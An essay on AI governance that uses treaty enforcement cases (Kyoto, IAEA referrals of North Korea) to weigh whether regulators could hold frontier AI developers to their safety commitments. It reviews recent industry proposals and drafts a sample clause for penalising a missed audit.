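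The main penalty had a serious flaw, because each country negotiated its own next allowance. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes faced a deduction of 130 million tonnes from that allowance. It could refuse to accept a new target unless its allowance was raised by 130 million tonnes, which would cancel the deduction. It could also refuse any new target, as Japan and Russia later did for other reasons, leaving no allowance to deduct from. If it accepted the smaller allowance and exceeded that too, the penalty would be another deduction.

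Canada avoided even this by withdrawing. It gave the required one year's notice in December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. Nobody could formally find that it had missed its target, because countries had not yet submitted their final accounts. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said withdrawal would save Canada about C$14 billion, mostly the cost of buying allowances to cover its excess emissions.

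The penalty probably wasn't Canada's main reason for leaving, since its government had long opposed the protocol and the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding targets under it. But a member that expects a penalty can weigh it against the consequences of leaving, which for Canada were minor. A treaty can discourage members from leaving to avoid a penalty by keeping them liable for any period that began before they gave notice. Most voluntary AI commitments are easier to leave than Kyoto was, because a company can drop them without notice.

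### When inspectors can only report a breach

The IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear sites and find that the country has broken its safeguards agreement, but the agency cannot impose UN sanctions. Its Board of Governors must report a breach to the Security Council, which has no duty to respond.

North Korea's case shows how long the gap between a finding and a penalty can be. In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples that suggested the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

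The board referred the case to the Council on 1 April 1993. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider and to cooperate with the agency, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, so the referral helped start something useful even though the Council did little itself.

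The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and the board referred the country to the Council again in February. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. This was more than three and a half years after the second referral and more than thirteen years after the first.

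The inspectors had detected the problem early. The delay came from the Council, where China opposed sanctions and other members preferred talks for their own reasons. Snapback partly addressed this kind of delay by making sanctions the default if the Council failed to agree. But it could only restore sanctions that the Council had already adopted, so it would not have helped with the first referral of North Korea.

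The Council is just as divided now. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for breaching its safeguards obligations. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026) reports that within about a day, Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances". METR's researchers at Anthropic are in a weaker position than the IAEA's inspectors, because they have no equivalent of the Council to report to.

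### Do most states comply anyway?

These four cases are all disputes, so they exaggerate how often treaties fail. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, usually without any threat of sanctions. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once they have signed, following the rules is often easier than reconsidering every decision.

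On this "managerial" view, most breaches result from problems such as ambiguous treaty terms, a government's lack of money or staff, or changes that take longer than negotiators expected, rather than from deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, open reporting, help settling disputes, and technical assistance. They see sanctions as costly, rarely used and often ineffective.

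George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. On their "enforcement" view, states gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so larger penalties are needed to stop them.

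Suppose ten countries each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and would cut that to 90 without a treaty. If a treaty requires 90, all ten comply and nothing changes. If it requires 60 and each country cuts to 70, none complies, but each emits 20 tonnes less than it would have without the treaty. The compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty works.

The two views are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. When Russia could not meet its 1990s deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals, the members of the Montreal Protocol gave it money to close its factories and restricted its exports of those chemicals. Russia stopped making them in 2000. Its problem was mostly a lack of money, which assistance could fix. A lack of means does not explain why North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites.

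The managerial view fits the vaguely worded 2023 White House commitments fairly well. Clearer wording and a required progress report would probably have improved compliance at little cost. The enforcement view better fits a promise to delay a valuable model, because the company would understand the promise and could afford to keep it, but might still earn more by breaking it.

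## Could a step-in rule hold AI developers to their commitments?

A developer that could easily keep a promise but would earn more by breaking it needs a reason to expect a penalty. Step-in rules in other fields worked best when they had most of six features: a way to detect breaches, a trigger that was hard to dispute, a neutral decision-maker, sanctions of different strengths, limits on the stronger party's powers, and a way to hand control back. The Clean Air Act has nearly all six, while the Cyprus treaty had little besides a trigger. The table compares what AI developers faced in December 2026.

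| Feature | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Evaluators inside some companies, incident reports under state laws, the European Commission's power to demand information | Equal access at every frontier developer |
| Clear trigger | Reporting deadlines in state laws | An agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities |
| Neutral decision-maker | Courts, for breaches of a statute | A body with technical staff and no stake in the result |
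| Graded sanctions | EU fines, restrictions and recalls | Federal penalties in the United States that are milder than an export ban |
| Limited scope | Legal limits on the Commission, but few on the US Commerce Department | Criteria and time limits for American orders |
| Return of control | Private negotiation | A published test that ends an intervention |

Detection is probably the easiest gap to close, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give evaluators employee-like access. However, according to the newsletter thezvi, the companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic also keeps its own safety policy separate from the framework it wrote for California's law, so an official who checks only the framework may learn little about the policy.

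Defining a clear trigger for the gravest dangers will take longer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Even simpler terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident. A first step-in rule should therefore depend on something any official can check, such as whether a report has arrived.

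### When a penalty comes too late

An AI developer might escape its regulator by moving faster than the regulator can act. The nuclear regulator could spend months warning the managers at Peach Bottom because the reactors would stay within its reach, and a factory does not escape the EPA by polluting more. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at the company. If that is roughly right, a developer that uses a new model for research early gains a lead that can grow as the model speeds up further research.

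Suppose each new model takes six months to train, and the law makes a developer wait three more months before using it to build the next one. In 18 months, a developer that obeyed the law would train two models, and one that ignored the wait would train three. Under the Clean Air Act, a state that submits no plan has 18 months before the first sanction. A regulator on that timetable would first punish the developer that broke the law when it was already one model ahead.

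A rule for AI therefore has to restrict the developer first and leave the argument about blame for later. Similarly, under the Iran nuclear agreement, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The penalty could also be a delay. A developer that used a model 60 days early might have to wait an extra 60 days before its next step. This would cancel the head start, although its staff would keep what they had learned.

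Neither method helps if nobody notices the breach. A release is public, but a company can use a new model for research in its own data centre without telling anyone. To detect this, evaluators would need records of which models did which jobs.

### When the government wants the model

The nuclear regulator also had no use of its own for Peach Bottom's electricity, whereas the US government wants to use AI models. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over restrictions on its use of the company's models, and President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

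This makes it hard to decide whether a block on a model should cover the government's own use. Officials may never impose a block that takes away a tool they rely on, but they may impose blocks too often if they can keep using the model while everyone else loses it.

The best answer is probably to separate the officials who decide whether to intervene from the departments that use the models, and to exempt only a short list of defensive uses. Congress could also make intervention a duty, so that outsiders could sue an agency that ignored a breach, as environmental groups did with the EPA. A lawsuit would take longer than a model release, but an agency that expected to be sued would have a reason to act promptly. These measures are unlikely to make a president block a model that the military urgently wants, so the developer of such a model can treat the chance of intervention as close to zero.

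### What Amodei's plan would do about a breach

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 comes closer to a step-in rule than the other industry proposals. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

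Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block commercial releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary decisions. Under the more specific rule on pace, officials could block a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

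Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. Anthropic has begun an experiment with a shorter, 14-day wait of its own.

The leading American developers are so close together that a 90-day wait could use up most of a leader's advantage. A leader would then gain a lot by cheating, so the rule would need unusually good enforcement. By contrast, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports.

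The essay's main response to an unsafe model is to block it. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, also proposed fines that would be tied to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to a summary by BestHub. With both powers, a regulator would have a mild penalty as well as a severe one.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic will lobby for any of this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is the October draft described earlier. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, that draft would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

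### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each limit. InfoCom notes in a separate article that the memo leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

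OpenAI would base the thresholds on a set of tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and a company accused of crossing the limit would hold most of the evidence.

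OpenAI's more detailed blueprint from June would make developers submit models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, before release. But as Khan points out, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. By contrast, the ship-boarding agreement with the Marshall Islands lets the stronger party act if the deadline passes.

### Hassabis's standards body

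In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Thomas (2026) had proposed a similar body in April, and Google had adopted the idea in June. Hassabis thinks an ordinary agency would be too slow and short of resources, but told The Economist it was important that this was "not just an industry body", according to Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*.

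The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed certain scores would take on extra responsibilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis expects the scheme to become mandatory, but until then a company that refused would face no formal penalty. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

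According to Fortune (2026), the SEC, which supervises FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA. In July, the White House was reportedly considering an AI version of FINRA under the SEC. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year, but in December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed it among ideas under discussion. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that even FINRA polices its members adequately and expects an AI version without an agency backing it to be weaker.

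### The bills for a ban and a kill switch

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence instead of relying on standards. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

The pause would be easier to enforce than the permanent ban. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for work that should have stopped. To enforce the ban, they would have to decide whether a model was more intelligent than people, which would raise the same measurement problems as OpenAI's limits. Both measures would legally bind every company, whether or not it had signed a commitment.

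A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, it would not cover a broken promise that created no emergency.

### A clause for a missed audit

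A clause for ordinary breaches could be fairly short. Suppose Congress sets up an independent agency and lets it enforce an agreement with frontier developers, who must sign if they want federal contracts. The part on audits might read as follows:

1. Trigger: Each company must send the agency a complete report from an approved outside auditor by 31 March every year. A company has missed its audit if the agency does not have the report by the end of that day.
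2. Notice: The agency tells the company the next day. The company then has 21 days to send the report, but until it does, it may not release a new frontier model or use one to build a successor. If this is its second missed audit in three years, fines start at once.
3. First sanction: After the 21 days, the company owes 0.05% of its annual turnover for each further day.
4. Second sanction: After 30 days of fines, the agency sends in its own auditor at the company's expense. The company must stop training more capable models, and the fines continue.
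5. Appeal: The company may ask a judge to decide, within ten days, whether the report arrived on time or something outside its control caused the delay. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the company wins, they end and the agency repays any fines.
6. Handback: The restrictions and fines end when the agency receives a complete report from either auditor. If the agency raises no objection within five working days, the report counts as complete.
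7. Leaving: A company must give 12 months' notice, and stays liable for every audit that falls due in that time.

The agency can detect this breach without an investigation. It has no discretion over the first two steps, so a friendly official cannot quietly excuse a company. The five-day limit gives the agency a reason to employ enough people to read the reports.

### Late, unwilling and gone

Suppose a company's auditor needs extra time to check some records, and the report arrives on 14 April. The company pays no fine, but if it had planned to release a model on 10 April, it has to wait a few days. This seems about right for an honest delay, since most late reports will probably have ordinary explanations.

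A second company, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, refuses to comply. It has a turnover of $60 billion and stands to gain $1 billion from an early release. Its fines start on 23 April at $30 million a day and reach a total of $900 million on 22 May. The agency's auditor arrives the next day. On 26 May the fines pass $1 billion, so the company would have done better to comply, even if it had ignored the ban on releases and made the $1 billion.

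If the company also locks the auditor out, the agency has to ask a court for help. The clause could make a lockout less likely by requiring cloud providers to suspend the company's new training runs, though that would not affect a developer with its own data centres. A company convinced that it was about to win the AI race might still accept all the fines, and the clause would then depend on the government's willingness to enforce a court order.

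A third company gives notice on 15 March, two weeks before its report is due. It still owes this year's audit, because withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. It can then leave two weeks before the next audit is due. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in a similar way. After leaving, the company loses its federal contracts but no longer needs an audit. It will stay if the contracts earn it $2 billion a year and avoiding audits is worth $1 billion, but leave if those figures are reversed. Only a law that applies to every developer would remove this choice.

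Like the Illinois law, the clause also does nothing about an undemanding audit that arrives on time. To prevent such audits, the agency would need its own list of minimum tests and enough qualified auditors that it could approve. California will soon start designating organisations that verify AI risks, so the agency might begin with those.

### Would it protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. According to Ya Libnan, he argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models. He says the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

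He has a point about fixed costs. A $20 million audit would be about 0.03% of turnover for the company with a turnover of $60 billion, and 4% for one with a turnover of $500 million.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as Hassabis would. Anthropic's June framework sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, but a company with less revenue could still be covered if it spent over $1 billion on AI research and trained a large enough model. An exemption helps only until a company outgrows it, and Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. A levy proportional to revenue would spread the cost much more fairly, and if the agency paid the auditors from that levy, companies would no longer choose and pay the people who check them.

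Companies can also capture the process by obtaining easy standards and then using them as proof of safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warn that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. This objection is harder to answer than Sacks's. Amodei would at least keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed every rule. The audit clause should likewise certify only that an audit took place.

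### Could officials misuse the power?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei talks at length about keeping AI under control but never about how to control the officials who could switch it off. The June order against Anthropic shows the worry is reasonable.

The audit clause limits the damage by giving officials very little to decide. They can find that a report is missing or incomplete, but they cannot use the clause against a company for its politics or its customers. The weak point is the word "complete", because a hostile agency could keep demanding more pages. A published list of required contents would help, and the judge should be able to rule on completeness as well as lateness.

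A narrow clause leaves officials with the powers they already have. Commerce could still send another letter like Lutnick's, even to a company with a perfect audit record. Developers would have more reason to accept a step-in rule if the same law limited such letters, as the FRONTIER Act would partly do.

### Would companies do less on their own?

A company that expects officials to catch its mistakes may spend less on looking for them. It may also treat the legal minimum as a target. Many British firms budgeted for the fee for missing their energy targets, and a developer could similarly plan to file every report on the last day before a penalty applies. The shorter grace period for a second missed audit should discourage that. Liability for careless harm matters more, because it gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no auditor has asked about.

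Before a law passes, some companies may put off expensive measures until they know what it will require. Others may act early to make a strict law seem unnecessary, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits that pattern, but it also fits Amodei's stated aim of showing that such rules are practical.

### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

An American step-in clause would not bind Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that published its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November. The model scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. Anyone can download its weights, so a later order to stop would have almost no effect. A hold on an open model is useful only before release, and China's government would have to impose it on Moonshot.

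Hassabis's rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. He expects other governments, perhaps one day including China's, to follow them to keep access to American technology and customers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman has proposed an international forum that would use access to models and markets as a similar incentive.

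Market access gives the United States some power over a foreign company that sells a service to Americans, but much less over one that publishes its model for free. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, but businesses that rely on it would object, since Chinese open models can cost as little as a thirtieth as much as American ones. China is also reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, so it could put pressure on the United States too.

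Chips offer stronger leverage. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He presents this mainly as a way to protect the American lead, which would give American developers time to be careful. Such an embargo would not enforce a safety promise, because China would lose the chips whatever it did, and there would be nothing left to withhold after a breach. To work as a sanction, the controls would have to loosen when Chinese developers accepted inspections and tighten when they broke the rules.

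Export controls also let some chips through. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The case has added to pressure in Congress for stricter controls.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, take a different approach in a draft international agreement from November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used to train any model and prohibited research leading towards superintelligence. Members would track AI chips and check how they were being used. Both countries would therefore accept the same limits, an arrangement that trade pressure alone does not offer China.

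Under such an agreement, the United States and China could each step in against their own developers, and together they could put heavy pressure on smaller countries. But no stronger party could step in against either of them. If the United States left, as it left the Iran agreement, China could respond by restricting trade or by resuming its own training, and resuming training would add to the danger. Washington can start applying trade pressure without China's consent, but that pressure weakens as China learns to make its own chips.

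Both approaches depend on being able to check what happens inside another country's data centres. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other have the option of an agreement later. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but the tools would take too long to develop in the middle of a crisis.
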